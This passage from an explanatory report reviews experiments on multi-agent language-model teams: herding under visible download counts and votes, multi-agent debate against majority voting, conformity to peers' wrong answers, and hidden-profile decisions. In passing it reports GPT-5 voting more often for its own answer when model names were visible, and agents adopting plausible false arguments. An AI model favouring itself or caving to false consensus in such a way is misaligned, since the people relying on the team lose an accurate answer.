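*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes a larger experiment, first published in 2017 with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, in which social influence did improve the group's estimate. The three researchers recruited 1,360 people online for tasks such as guessing the number of sweets in a jar. Some worked in networks of 40 where everyone had the same number of neighbours, and others in networks of the same size where one randomly chosen person had far more links than anyone else. People in both kinds of network estimated alone, then revised twice after seeing their neighbours' average. A control group revised without seeing anyone else's estimates.

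Diversity fell by 43% in the decentralised networks and 42% in the centralised ones, but the effects on accuracy differed. In the decentralised networks, the error of the group's mean fell by 10% and that of its median by 12%. The control group's mean and median did not improve significantly. In the centralised networks, the error of the mean fell by 43% when the central person's first estimate pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away from it. The correlation between the central person's initial distance from the group mean and the group's later movement was 0.92, much as DeGroot averaging predicts.

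The central person was chosen at random, so the result is not evidence against putting a more capable agent at the hub. It also does not show that decentralised networks are better in general. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of centralisation depends on how the initial estimates are distributed.

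If everyone were equally stubborn, DeGroot averaging alone would leave the mean of a decentralised network unchanged. Becker attributes the improvement to people with better first estimates revising them less, even after allowing for how far they were from their neighbours, which gave them more influence on where the group ended up. Yazici and colleagues assigned stubbornness to their agents at random, which removes that advantage. The GPT-4o agents in Hao and colleagues' experiment, which were not told how stubborn to be, showed it only slightly, switching to a right answer barely more often than away from one.

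## When agents can see earlier votes and rankings

The agents that De Marzo and colleagues studied converged after reading only a list of one another's choices. Many working teams share something similar, such as a running vote, a ranking or a count of approvals. This can lead to herding, in which early choices decide later ones because each agent follows the choices it can see. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a test for herding with 168,480 agents that never exchanged a message.

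### The same songs in parallel worlds

Their design comes from Music Lab, a study of people reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). The researchers offered 14,341 website visitors 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The site divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own counts starting at zero.

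Different songs won in different worlds, so quality alone did not decide success. The best songs, judged by the downloads of people who saw no counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Success became more unequal and less predictable when the site ranked the songs by downloads instead of scattering them across a grid.

Hashemi and colleagues generated 48 new songs and gave their agents the titles and lyrics but no audio. Each agent had an age, a gender, a country and two favourite kinds of music. Each agent chose four titles from the full list, read those lyrics, and answered yes or no to whether it would recommend each song. Every yes raised that song's count before the next agent's turn.

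Each of 13 models supplied the agents for 17 worlds. In the independent world, 1,440 agents saw no counts. In eight "weak influence" worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw the counts beside the song titles, which were in random order. In eight "strong influence" worlds of the same size, the list also ranked the songs by count, and the prompt explained the ranking.

### How far, and how differently each time

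Hashemi and colleagues used two main measures. Kullback–Leibler divergence compares each song's share of recommendations in an influence world, p(i), with its share in the independent world, q(i):

D = Σᵢ p(i) ln[p(i) / q(i)]

It is zero when the shares match. (They add 0.5 to every count first, so that no share is zero.) Unpredictability compares the influence worlds with each other. For each song, it takes the average gap in share over all 28 pairs of worlds, then averages those gaps over the 48 songs:

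uᵢ = average of |pⱼ(i) − pₖ(i)| over all pairs of worlds j and k

U = average of uᵢ over all songs

Suppose four songs each get 25% of recommendations in the independent world. In one influence world, the first song gets 70% and the others 10% each, so D = 0.7 ln 2.8 + 0.3 ln 0.4 = 0.45. If a second influence world has the same shares, U is zero because each song does equally well in both. If the second song gets the 70% there instead, D is still 0.45 but U is 0.3.

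All 13 models moved away from their independent choices under both kinds of influence. On average, they diverged about nine times as far as the people in Music Lab under weak influence and four times as far under strong influence. Models without extended reasoning diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 nearly matched the human figure under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, diverged more than eight times as far.

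The outcomes also varied widely between worlds. Under strong influence, U averaged 0.0239 across the models, which means that on average 57% of recommendations would have to move to make two worlds match (0.0239 × 48 / 2). Between random halves of the independent population, the figure is 7%. Models without extended reasoning were more than twice as unpredictable as people under both kinds of influence. Reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable than people on average, and three of them were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence.

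### Early movers

The first 30 agents make up about 4% of a world, but their choices usually predicted later popularity better than the model's independent choices did. The table shows correlations under strong influence for people and seven of the models. The index is a general measure of capability from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Population | Capability index | Correlation with independent choices | Correlation of first 30 with later agents |
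|---|---|---|---|
| People | n/a | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 nano | 19 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

With Gemma 3 4B, the first 30 agents effectively determined the ranking for the other 690. Among people under weak influence, the first 30 people's choices predicted later choices poorly (0.32), while independent choices predicted them well (0.74). Among models under weak influence, early agents' choices predicted later choices better than independent choices did in 12 of 13 cases.

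More capable models herded less. The rank correlation between the index and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weaker correlation fell just short of statistical significance. With only 13 models, the effect of general capability cannot be separated from the effects of extended reasoning or differences in training. GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model with a low index, behaved more like the models without reasoning. Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to be less susceptible on simple tasks like this one, but warn that harder tasks, arguments between agents and incentives to conform could make them more susceptible.

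Lowering the randomness of the models' output did not reduce herding. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four cut average divergence under strong influence from 1.19 to 0.75, so some of the herding happened because agents never read the unpopular songs.

### The comparison with people

The human figures are only a rough benchmark, as Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge. People listened to music and chose what to download, while agents read lyrics and recommended songs. People also favoured songs near the top of a list even when they saw no counts, which most of the models barely did. This preference may have inflated the human results under strong influence and hidden part of the gap between people and agents.

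The divergence measure, D, may also exaggerate the gap because the models' recommendations were much more concentrated than people's downloads even without counts, so more songs had tiny independent shares. A song that reaches a 10% share adds 0.16 to D if it started at 2%, but 0.39 if it started at 0.2%. Measured by the correlations in the table, several models stayed closer to their independent choices than people did.

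Musical taste also has no right answer. The independent world shows which songs a model picks alone, mostly from titles, and different preferences in another world aren't errors. The experiment is good evidence that a visible count can lead a group to favor songs because of chance early choices, rather than its members' independent preferences. Testing whether this makes a group less accurate would require tasks with right answers.

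### When a bad lead corrects itself

In Music Lab, popularity moved closer to people's independent preferences in the second half of 15 of the 16 influence worlds. The rank correlation between the two rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the models, the change varied in direction and averaged close to zero under strong influence. This lack of consistent correction is less worrying for GPT-5, whose popular songs already matched its independent choices well, than for Gemma 3 4B. Longer runs might have shown some correction.

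Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, gives the condition for an inferior option A to keep its lead:

P(next person chooses A) ≥ share of earlier people who chose A

Suppose only 15% of people would choose A on their own, but by chance 95% of the first people to choose picked it. If later people give equal weight to their own preference and the crowd's, 55% of them choose A, so its lead shrinks. After an equal number of later people have chosen, A's overall share is 75%, and the next person has only a 45% chance of choosing it.

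A bad lead will fade in this way under any rule that averages an agent's own preference with the crowd's. It lasts only if agents choose the majority option more often than its share of the group, as language models with a majority force above 1 do on De Marzo and colleagues' curve.

People mostly seem to stay below the threshold. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, actors gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. Van de Rijt's reanalysis found that 37% of people followed a unanimous group, but only 9% did when one other person gave the right answer. False popularity can still last for a while. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts secretly inverted the download counts in a music market with 12,207 participants. For most songs the false popularity became real, though the most appealing songs eventually recovered.

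Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, directly measured how language models respond to a count. They told agents how many of the accounts they followed had shared a political post, then asked whether they would share it. An agent almost never shared the post when 2 of 10 accounts had, but when 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. The effect of a scoreboard therefore depends on the number of votes as well as the percentage. Baumann and Starnini tested only one small model, Mistral 7B, and instructed it to maximise engagement, which probably made it more likely to share posts that were already popular.

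### Four models that vote until they agree

Questions with right answers are closer to the work of a team of analysts. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, gave such questions to a team made up of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. At each step, an agent either proposes a new answer or votes for an existing one. A new answer cancels the votes already cast, so that everyone can reconsider. When all have voted, the agent whose answer won reads every answer and the reasons for the votes, then writes the final response.

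By default, agents see the answers but neither the names of the models behind them nor one another's votes. In that form, the team roughly matched the best single model on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Team | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 87.4% | 85.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 88.0% | 87.4% (GPT-5) |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 68.3% | 69.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

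None of these gaps is statistically significant. The team's practical advantage is that nobody has to know in advance which model is best for a task. On GPQA-Diamond, at least one agent had the right answer to 95.5% of the questions, about eight percentage points more than the team answered correctly.

Tian and colleagues then showed voters which model had written each answer on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-5 voted for its own answer 88.4% of the time, up from 81.0% without the names. Its answer won on 40.9% of questions, up from 29.8%, and ties rose from 14.1% to 23.2%. In 43 of the 46 ties, at least two agents had voted for their own answers.

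Showing agents the running votes produced herding. The answer that received the first vote won 67.8% of the time, compared with 54.1% when votes were hidden. For GPT-5's answers, the figure rose from 40% to 80%. Some agents cited an answer's existing majority as a reason to vote for it.

Tian and colleagues conclude that visible votes speed up agreement and sometimes end the process too early. But they give no accuracy scores for the versions with names or visible votes, so the effect of the herding on accuracy is unknown. The first answer to win a vote may often be the best one. Voters also saw the reasons behind earlier votes, so good arguments could explain some of the faster agreement.

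Seeing other agents' answers, as opposed to their votes, can help. On a question about the distance to a quasar, Claude first answered 6 billion parsecs. It then noticed that two other agents had reached about 6.1 and 8.95 billion, rechecked the calculation, and changed its answer to the correct 8 billion, which neither of the others had reached.

### Hiring from ten equal groups

A vote count shows only what other agents chose. Sharing how those choices turned out gives agents real evidence, but it can produce herding too. In *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, Gao and Bai (2025) had ten GPT-4o agents act as hiring managers for 200 rounds. Each round, every manager hired from one of ten groups of candidates and learned whether the hire succeeded. Managers saw a summary of how each group had performed, based either on only their own hires or on everyone's.

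When one group was better than the rest, managers who shared results found it faster and earned 4.75% more. When all ten groups were equally good, sharing had no benefit, yet about 80% of hires went to a single group. Managers working alone gave each group between 5% and 15% of hires.

Gao and Bai measured this concentration by entropy:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is group k's share of all hires. Sharing lowered entropy by 58.4%, from about 2.9 to 1.2. An entropy of H corresponds to hires spread evenly over 2ᴴ groups, so the effective number of groups fell from about 7.5 to about 2.3.

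This can happen even when every manager is unbiased and rational. Suppose every group succeeds half the time, and managers start with no information. After one success, a simple Bayesian estimate of that group's success rate is 2/3, and after one failure it is 1/3. Ten managers working alone see different groups succeed early by chance, so they come to favour different groups. If they pool their results, they all see the same early leader, hire from it, and stop testing the groups that started badly.

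Simulated managers that followed Bayesian rules showed a weaker version of the same pattern, and their entropy was 11% lower when they shared results. Among 2,000 human participants, who played for 50 rounds, sharing raised earnings by 17% when one group was best and lowered entropy by 48.5% when all were equal. The human and model results are not directly comparable because the runs differed in length. A revised version, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, adds experiments with hiring professionals and reports the same two effects.

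The gain in efficiency may depend on how agents receive the shared information. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), agents that could see which good options their peers were choosing converged on those options and stopped trying others. Prompting them to explore more widely did not make them reliably better than agents working alone.

### A shared scoreboard among analysts

None of these experiments showed a scoreboard to a team writing an investment report, so we can only infer its effects there. Suppose the fund's five analysts vote in turn on whether a company is sound. Each analyst's own research is right 70% of the time, with independent errors, and each can see the earlier votes. An analyst follows its own research unless one side leads by two votes, in which case it rationally joins that side, because two earlier findings outweigh one. Economists call the result an information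 cascade.

The first two analysts are both right 49% of the time, both wrong 9%, and split 42%. After a split, the next two start afresh. The majority of the five is therefore right with probability:

0.49 + 0.42 × 0.49 + 0.42² × 0.7 = 0.819

That is only slightly below the 83.7% for a secret vote, but the gap widens as the team grows. With 25 analysts, a visible vote is right about 84% of the time and a secret one about 98%.

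Even in the small team, agreement is much weaker evidence when analysts can see earlier votes. The five analysts are then unanimous 58% of the time and right in 84% of those cases, compared with 17% and 98.6% when they vote secretly. If a lead agent sees five votes to buy, they could reflect the research of only two analysts.

A shared draft or running summary could have the same effect even if agents can't see any votes. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) asked the agents in failed teams, including a twelve-agent trading system, to identify what caused the failure. The agents always voted privately, but in one version they first read a shared document containing everyone's assessments. The share of unanimous votes was higher there in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, rising from 0–39% to 30–79%. Accuracy fell by as much as 49 percentage points,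 because the agents often agreed on the wrong cause.

A running summary may also narrow what analysts investigate, much as the song counts affected which lyrics agents read. If the summary lists debt and competition as the company's main risks, the next analyst may look further into those and never open the file on a lawsuit. If the lead agent shows such a summary to every analyst, the team works more like a hybrid.

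When analysts share a file, an analyst's first verdict is independent only if the analyst submits it before reading the others' conclusions in the file. Analysts could still share documents and figures from the start. But the hiring experiment shows that even accurate shared evidence can lead everyone to examine the same options, so the lead agent may need to assign someone to the options the team has stopped examining.

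## Debate on questions with known answers

In the experiments on votes and rankings, agents mostly saw only what others had chosen, but in multi-agent debate they also see the reasoning behind those choices. Several agents answer a question separately, read one another's responses, and revise their own, usually for two or three rounds before a vote. When the question has a known answer, researchers can check whether an agent that changes its answer is moving closer to the correct one or just closer to the group's.

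*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) made the procedure popular. In one of its examples, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One ChatGPT agent counted 225 gems and the other 595. After reading the other's work, the first agent corrected the number of rubies but not the emeralds and answered 560. In the next round it gave the correct answer, 595.

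Debate among three agents scored 81.8% on arithmetic, compared with 69.0% for a vote among three agents that did not communicate. On school maths problems, the scores were 85% and 81%. With standard errors of about four points, that gap could easily be due to chance. Debate also made at least twice as many model calls as the vote. Du and colleagues described their agents as "agreeable" and found that prompts encouraging stubbornness led to longer debates and better answers.

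Some of debate's early advantage may have come from the software that extracted the agents' answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, repeated the school maths comparison with a small Qwen model. Using the 2023 rules for extracting the final number from an agent's text, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. When they had agents state the final answer in a fixed format, the vote scored higher, at 94.0% to debate's 88.7%.

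### Why talking might change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues explain the strength of voting with a simple model of belief. Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer, and gives an answer with a probability equal to its share of the total. After each round, the agent adds one to the count of each answer it reads, including its own. If it reads n answers and c of them are right, its new belief in the right answer is:

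p = (count for the right answer + c) / (total count + n)

Suppose five identical agents start with seven counts for the right answer and three for a wrong one, so each is right 70% of the time. On average 3.5 of the five answers will be right, so the expected new belief is (7 + 3.5) / (10 + 5) = 0.70, unchanged from the start. If four or five agents are right, everyone's belief rises to 0.73 or 0.80. If three or fewer are right, it falls to 0.67 or lower. The rises and falls cancel when weighted by their probabilities. This makes the belief a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value.

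This exchange slightly lowers the accuracy of the majority vote, from 83.7% with five independent agents to 82.6%. Each agent is still right 70% of the time on average, but all five agents' beliefs have risen or fallen together.

The theorem assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. This holds if identical agents all read each other, but not in general if they are connected in a ring. The theorem also assumes that every answer counts equally, regardless of the reasoning given for it. The result depends mostly on this second assumption, because an agent that only counts answers cannot learn from an argument. The theorem therefore describes debate among agents that cannot tell good reasoning from bad, and experiments are needed to show how closely real models resemble them.

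In tests by Choi and colleagues, five agents answered questions from seven benchmarks. Voting needed five model calls per question, and a two-round debate needed 15. With Qwen, voting averaged 76.9% accuracy, debate 73.8% and a single agent 72.1%. With a small Llama model, the figures were 72.4%, 69.3% and 62.0%. Qwen's whole gap between voting and debate came from 100 arithmetic questions, and the two methods tied at about 73% on the other six benchmarks. With three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks, voting and debate were within two points of each other.

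Choi and colleagues also tried a central agent that read the others' answers and wrote a new one each round. With Qwen, it averaged 66–67%, lower than an agent working alone, mainly because it did badly on arithmetic and school maths.

The agents' average accuracy stayed roughly level over five rounds on most benchmarks, as the theorem predicts, but the Qwen agents fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. The published curves also seem to begin after the first exchange of answers. Qwen agents averaged 54% on arithmetic in "round 1", but a single Qwen agent scored 81%, and a vote among agents averaging 54% would be unlikely to reach the reported 99%. If the curves do begin after the first exchange, that exchange sharply lowered accuracy, which a martingale cannot explain.

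### What would make debate useful

To see how much debate could gain, Choi and colleagues froze any agent as soon as it gave the right answer. On formal logic, this raised the score after five rounds from 50% to 68%. This method requires knowing the answers, so they also tried using the majority as a guide. In one version, agents that agreed with the previous majority kept their answers, and in another, each agent adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both versions improved on ordinary debate, but their average scores were still lower than the plain vote's.

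Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, extend the counting model to agents that check arguments. An agent adds extra counts to the answers that survive its checks, and its belief in the right answer rises only if:

extra counts for the right answer / all extra counts > current belief in the right answer

If each of the five agents at 0.70 adds five extra counts and 80% of these go to the right answer, expected belief rises to 0.725. If 60% do, it falls to 0.675, even though the checks are right more often than not. So agents that are already good at a task need to judge answers more accurately to benefit from debating it.

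Several methods can create this upward drift. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) weights answers by the agents' stated confidence, which works if confident agents are right more often. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains agents so that their private criticism of what they read tends to favour the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the martingale result alongside a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues that gives conditions under which debate beats a majority vote.

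Models seem to have some of the judgement this requires. Zhao and colleagues took correct and incorrect arguments from earlier debates, removed every mention of the answer, and matched them for length. On two benchmarks, two small models favoured the right answer more after reading the correct arguments than after reading the incorrect ones, and the odds differed by a factor of at least seven.

### Separating conformity from second thoughts

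Hao and colleagues also tested whether reading peers' reasoning adds anything to the effects of reconsidering alone and seeing peers' answers. Their five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam with up to ten options per question. The next stage used 1,040 disputed questions, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent answered these questions again under all three conditions, starting from the same first answer each time.

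| Agent's behaviour | Pairs | Share | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed on reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.0% | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Held firm alone, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing answers | 960 | 18.5% | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Held firm in both cases, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing reasoning | 487 | 9.4% | 146 | 166 | 175 |
| Other changes | 143 | 2.8% | | | |
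| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% | | | |

Agents in the largest group needed no peers to change their answers. Hao and colleagues call the second group "strict conformity". Agents in the third group changed their answers only after reading their peers' reasoning, and slightly more of them went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign here that reading the arguments helped.

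These counts are slightly biased against debate, since an agent can adopt the right answer only if a peer has it. Of the agents that kept a wrong answer when working alone, 49.2% had no peer with the right answer. Hao and colleagues therefore compared agents that had a chance to improve with agents that had a chance to get worse, adjusting for how many peers supported their first answer. When these agents saw only their peers' answers, 33.1% of the wrong agents switched to the right answer and 24.4% of the right agents switched to a wrong one. When they also saw their peers' reasoning, the figures were 40.4% and 32.1%.

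GPT-4o favoured correct answers by eight or nine points, contrary to the counting model. Adding reasoning made agents more willing to switch in both directions but left that advantage almost unchanged. One explanation is that an agent can sometimes recognise the right answer with or without an argument. In that case, some of the 349 helpful switches in the "strict conformity" group were closer to correction than the label suggests.

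The number of correct peers still strongly affected accuracy. In a separate test on agents that had first answered wrongly, Hao and colleagues varied how many of their four peers were correct. The agents' accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

In Solomon Asch's line experiments, a single ally sharply reduced conformity, but the participants could already see the right answer. These agents had started with a wrong one. People answering alone also almost never misjudged the lines. GPT-4o's answers are far less steady when it works alone, so the reconsidering condition is essential.

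Each agent reconsidered alone only once, and some that kept their answers might have changed them on a second attempt, so the 960 probably include some changes that peers did not cause. The main experiment also covers only one round of exchange among copies of one older model. Newer models varied widely when Hao and colleagues repeated the test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its disputed answers when reconsidering alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

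On the disputed questions, individual accuracy rose from 36.9% at first to 42.2% after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after a full exchange. Across all 4,900 questions, the vote was right 76.2% of the time at first and 77.35% of the time after either reconsidering or a full exchange. Compared with reconsidering, the exchange corrected 107 votes but made another 107 wrong, and it used 57% more tokens.

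Plausible false arguments are a particular danger. Hao and colleagues picked 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and showed it one peer with a wrong answer. It adopted the bare answer 64% of the time. With filler text that did not address the problem, the figure was 78%, and with a plausible false argument it was 87%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash saw through the filler, which lowered its rate from 20% to 12%, but a false argument raised it to 37%. (The cases were chosen for GPT-4o's weaknesses, so the two models' overall levels aren't comparable.)

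Hao and colleagues took the 20% of agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer and told them to be more independent. This reduced both harmful and helpful answer changes, with no detectable effect on accuracy.

### Unanimous and wrong

Many debate systems stop when everyone agrees and treat the agreement as a sign of reliability. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, measured how often that agreement is wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B first answered MMLU-Pro questions separately, then debated them for three rounds. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions. By the end, all three agreed on a wrong answer to 469 of those (23.9%). The share ranged from 12.1% in maths to 34.8% in law.

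The agents reached a correct consensus on 3,434 questions and a wrong one on 586. They had agreed from the start on only 117 of those 586. From these counts, agreement that existed before the debate was wrong about 5% of the time, and agreement that formed during it was wrong about 26% of the time. At least part of the difference arose because disputed questions are harder. A vote after the debate was more accurate than a vote before it.

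Wang and colleagues' remedy is to pass doubtful cases to a person. Each agent gives every option a probability, and the system averages these across agents and keeps the options that score above a cut-off. It uses questions with known answers to set the cut-off just low enough to keep the right answer 95% of the time. The system acts if one option remains and asks a person if several do. Statisticians call this method conformal prediction.

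The cut-off depends on the subject. After the last round, a maths answer needed an average probability of at least 26% to stay on the list. In law, where the agents were often confidently wrong, 0.3% was enough, and the lists included seven of the ten options on average.

At that point the system flagged 81.9% of the wrong unanimous answers and 31.9% of the correct ones, so a person would review nearly 1,600 unanimous answers to find 480 mistakes. The system failed in two subjects, catching only 11.4% of the wrong unanimous answers in maths and flagging almost every answer in law, right or wrong. A simple rule that flagged an answer whenever the top option's average probability was below 95% did about as well overall, catching 79.4% of the wrong answers and flagging 26.8% of the right ones.

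The conformal method adds a guarantee that, on new questions like those used for calibration, the list will contain the right answer at least about 95% of the time. The guarantee applies to a round chosen in advance, and it doesn't mean that a one-option list is right 95% of the time. When Wang and colleagues let the system act as soon as one option remained, it was right on 90–97% of the MMLU-Pro questions it settled before the last round. Stopping at consensus settled far more questions, with an accuracy of 68–95%. The conformal system settled only 6.2% of the law questions on its own.

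### Overruling a majority

Another option is to let the minority win when its case looks stronger. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) ran debates between GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,754 questions from six benchmarks. The agents finished split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of those, or 25.5%. Siding with the minority on only those 175 questions would raise accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%, but always siding with it would greatly reduce accuracy.

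Their system uses decision trees trained on 22 features of the debate. Some features describe behaviour, such as whether the minority introduced new arguments and how often each side endorsed the other's reasoning. Others are GPT-4o's ratings of the arguments. The trees overruled the majority 48 times and were right 39 times, a net gain of 30 questions, or 1.71 percentage points.

That figure is probably too high, because the system's designers chose the cut-off for each benchmark using the same predictions they scored, although the trees made those predictions on questions outside their training data. The best single cut-off for all six benchmarks gave a gain of 1.08 points, but they chose it on the same data too. A fair test would fix the cut-off before running the system on new questions.

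The comparison with a model as judge is more relevant to teams with a lead agent. When GPT-4o read the full debates and decided who was right, it correctly sided with the minority in 70 cases but overturned a correct majority in 94, leaving accuracy 1.37 points below the vote. Chuan He and colleagues attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters. GPT-4o may also have been too quick to overrule the majority, since it intervened more than three times as often as the decision trees. A newer model, or one told to overrule only on strong evidence, might do better.

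### Debate against a vote at the same cost

Debate should be compared with a vote that uses as much compute, because extra independent answers also improve accuracy. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debate among three agents over three rounds beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three benchmarks, averaged over 23 small models. The advantage disappeared when debate was compared with a vote among nine independent answers from the same model. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight average advantage for debate over voting, with many wins and losses that cancel out.

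Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) point out in *Think More or Read More?* that if an agent has a fixed total number of tokens, each message it reads leaves fewer for its own reasoning. Across five open models and four reasoning tasks, a vote matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings, and debate was significantly better in 0.5%. The gap nearly vanished when the token limit was high. They also cite work by Wunderlich and colleagues, which found that debate did better than voting when each agent had its own token budget.

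Debate can also lower accuracy. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), one small Mistral model scored 24.7% on hard school maths problems alone and 20.7% after debate. It scored 48.3% when agents revised their own work in isolation, which used less than half as many tokens as debate. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), debate lowered accuracy on a commonsense benchmark for every combination of models tested.

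The best recent evidence for debate comes from Zhao and colleagues. They compared debates among four agents with a vote among 20 answers, using the same computing budget, on maths, graduate science and five exam subjects. With Qwen3-4B, the vote averaged 71.6% and ordinary debate 74.8%. With OLMo-3-7B, the vote averaged 58.2% and debate 60.1%. Most of Qwen's gain came from 60 questions on moral disputes, where the score rose from 30% to 50%. Without that subject, the gap shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. OLMo's gains came from graduate science, computer science and accounting, and its scores fell on both maths tests.

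Giving the agents different strengths helped further. Zhao and colleagues added small random changes to copies of a model's weights, then picked four whose answers covered different questions, without using any correct answers to choose them. This raised the averages to 76.2% and 61.5%. To check that the gain came from discussion, they also applied their final judging step to the opening answers, which gave 76.5% across four teams and five benchmarks, compared with 78.3–78.5% after two or three rounds.

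A larger model also gained a little from debate in *MADIAVE* (2025), where the task was to infer product attributes not stated in a listing. Two GPT-4o agents debating over five rounds scored 87.9%, while a vote among ten separate GPT-4o answers scored 86.7%. Both methods used ten calls, but the debating agents processed more text.

All these agents worked from the same question, so they could correct one another's reasoning but had no private facts to share or withhold. In this setting, debate has had modest success, mostly outside maths. In maths, taking a vote among independent answers already works well.

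Agents can lose correct answers even in a debate that improves accuracy overall. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, on 300 exam questions, debate raised accuracy from 72.3% to 76.3%. At least one of the four agents had the right answer on 84.0% of the questions at the start, but on only 76.3% after five rounds. A lead agent that read only the last round would have had no correct answer to choose on the other 23.7%.

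## When each agent holds part of the evidence

A vote can often replace a debate when all agents have the same facts, but not when each holds different facts, because the right answer may then be one that no agent would choose alone. This is the strongest case for letting agents communicate. Yet teams of language models often talk at length and still choose the option favoured by the facts they all had at the start.

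### A hire that no agent would make alone

Suppose three agents must hire either Tom or Ines, and every fact counts equally.

| Who knows | Facts for Tom | Facts for Ines |
|---|---|---|
| All three agents | Ten years' experience; has managed a large team; interviewed well | Has the right degree |
| a₁ only | | Cut costs by a fifth in her last job |
| a₂ only | | Her former staff praise her |
| a₃ only | | Speaks the main client's language |

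Each agent sees three facts for Tom and two for Ines, so all three prefer Tom. Together, they know four facts for Ines and three for Tom. A secret vote would unanimously pick Tom, even though Ines is the better choice. Condorcet's theorem doesn't justify trusting the majority here, because it assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than a coin toss, and these voters do worse.

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced this kind of hidden profile in an experiment where groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight positive attributes and the others had four each. When every student read everything, 83% of 18 groups chose the best candidate. When each student read only two of the best candidate's positive attributes, 18% of 38 groups chose that candidate, although the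 instructions had warned students that others might know things they didn't. In the groups where every member's facts favored the same rival, support for that rival rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after.

Stasser and Titus explain this by biased sampling. People mention only some of what they know, and a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. If each agent in the hiring example has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact it knows, a fact shared by all of them comes up 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³) and a private fact comes up 30% of the time. On average, the discussion then contains 2.0 facts for Tom and 1.6 for Ines. People also tend to mention facts that support their current preference, which adds to Tom's advantage. All seven groups that found the best candidate from partial facts had at least two members who favoured that candidate before the discussion began.

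A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, cited in *Consilience* (2026), also found that human groups discussed facts every member knew far more than facts only one member knew. The groups were much less likely to find the right answer when it depended on those unshared facts.

### Anthropic's test

Anthropic gave hidden profiles to groups of four Claude agents in August 2026. The agents discussed two options, such as job applicants, investments or properties, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, the better option won a majority in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5 and in 17–36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option nearly every time.

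If four agents each voted by coin toss, the better option would get at least three votes 31% of the time. Groups on most of these models did about that well or worse, even though a single member with the full file could have chosen almost perfectly.

The group can succeed only if an agent realises that its private fact is decisive and the others believe it over an apparent consensus. Anthropic compares the failures to those of human groups, where people either never mention such facts or stop pressing them once the group seems to agree. The published scores don't show which failure was more common among the agents.

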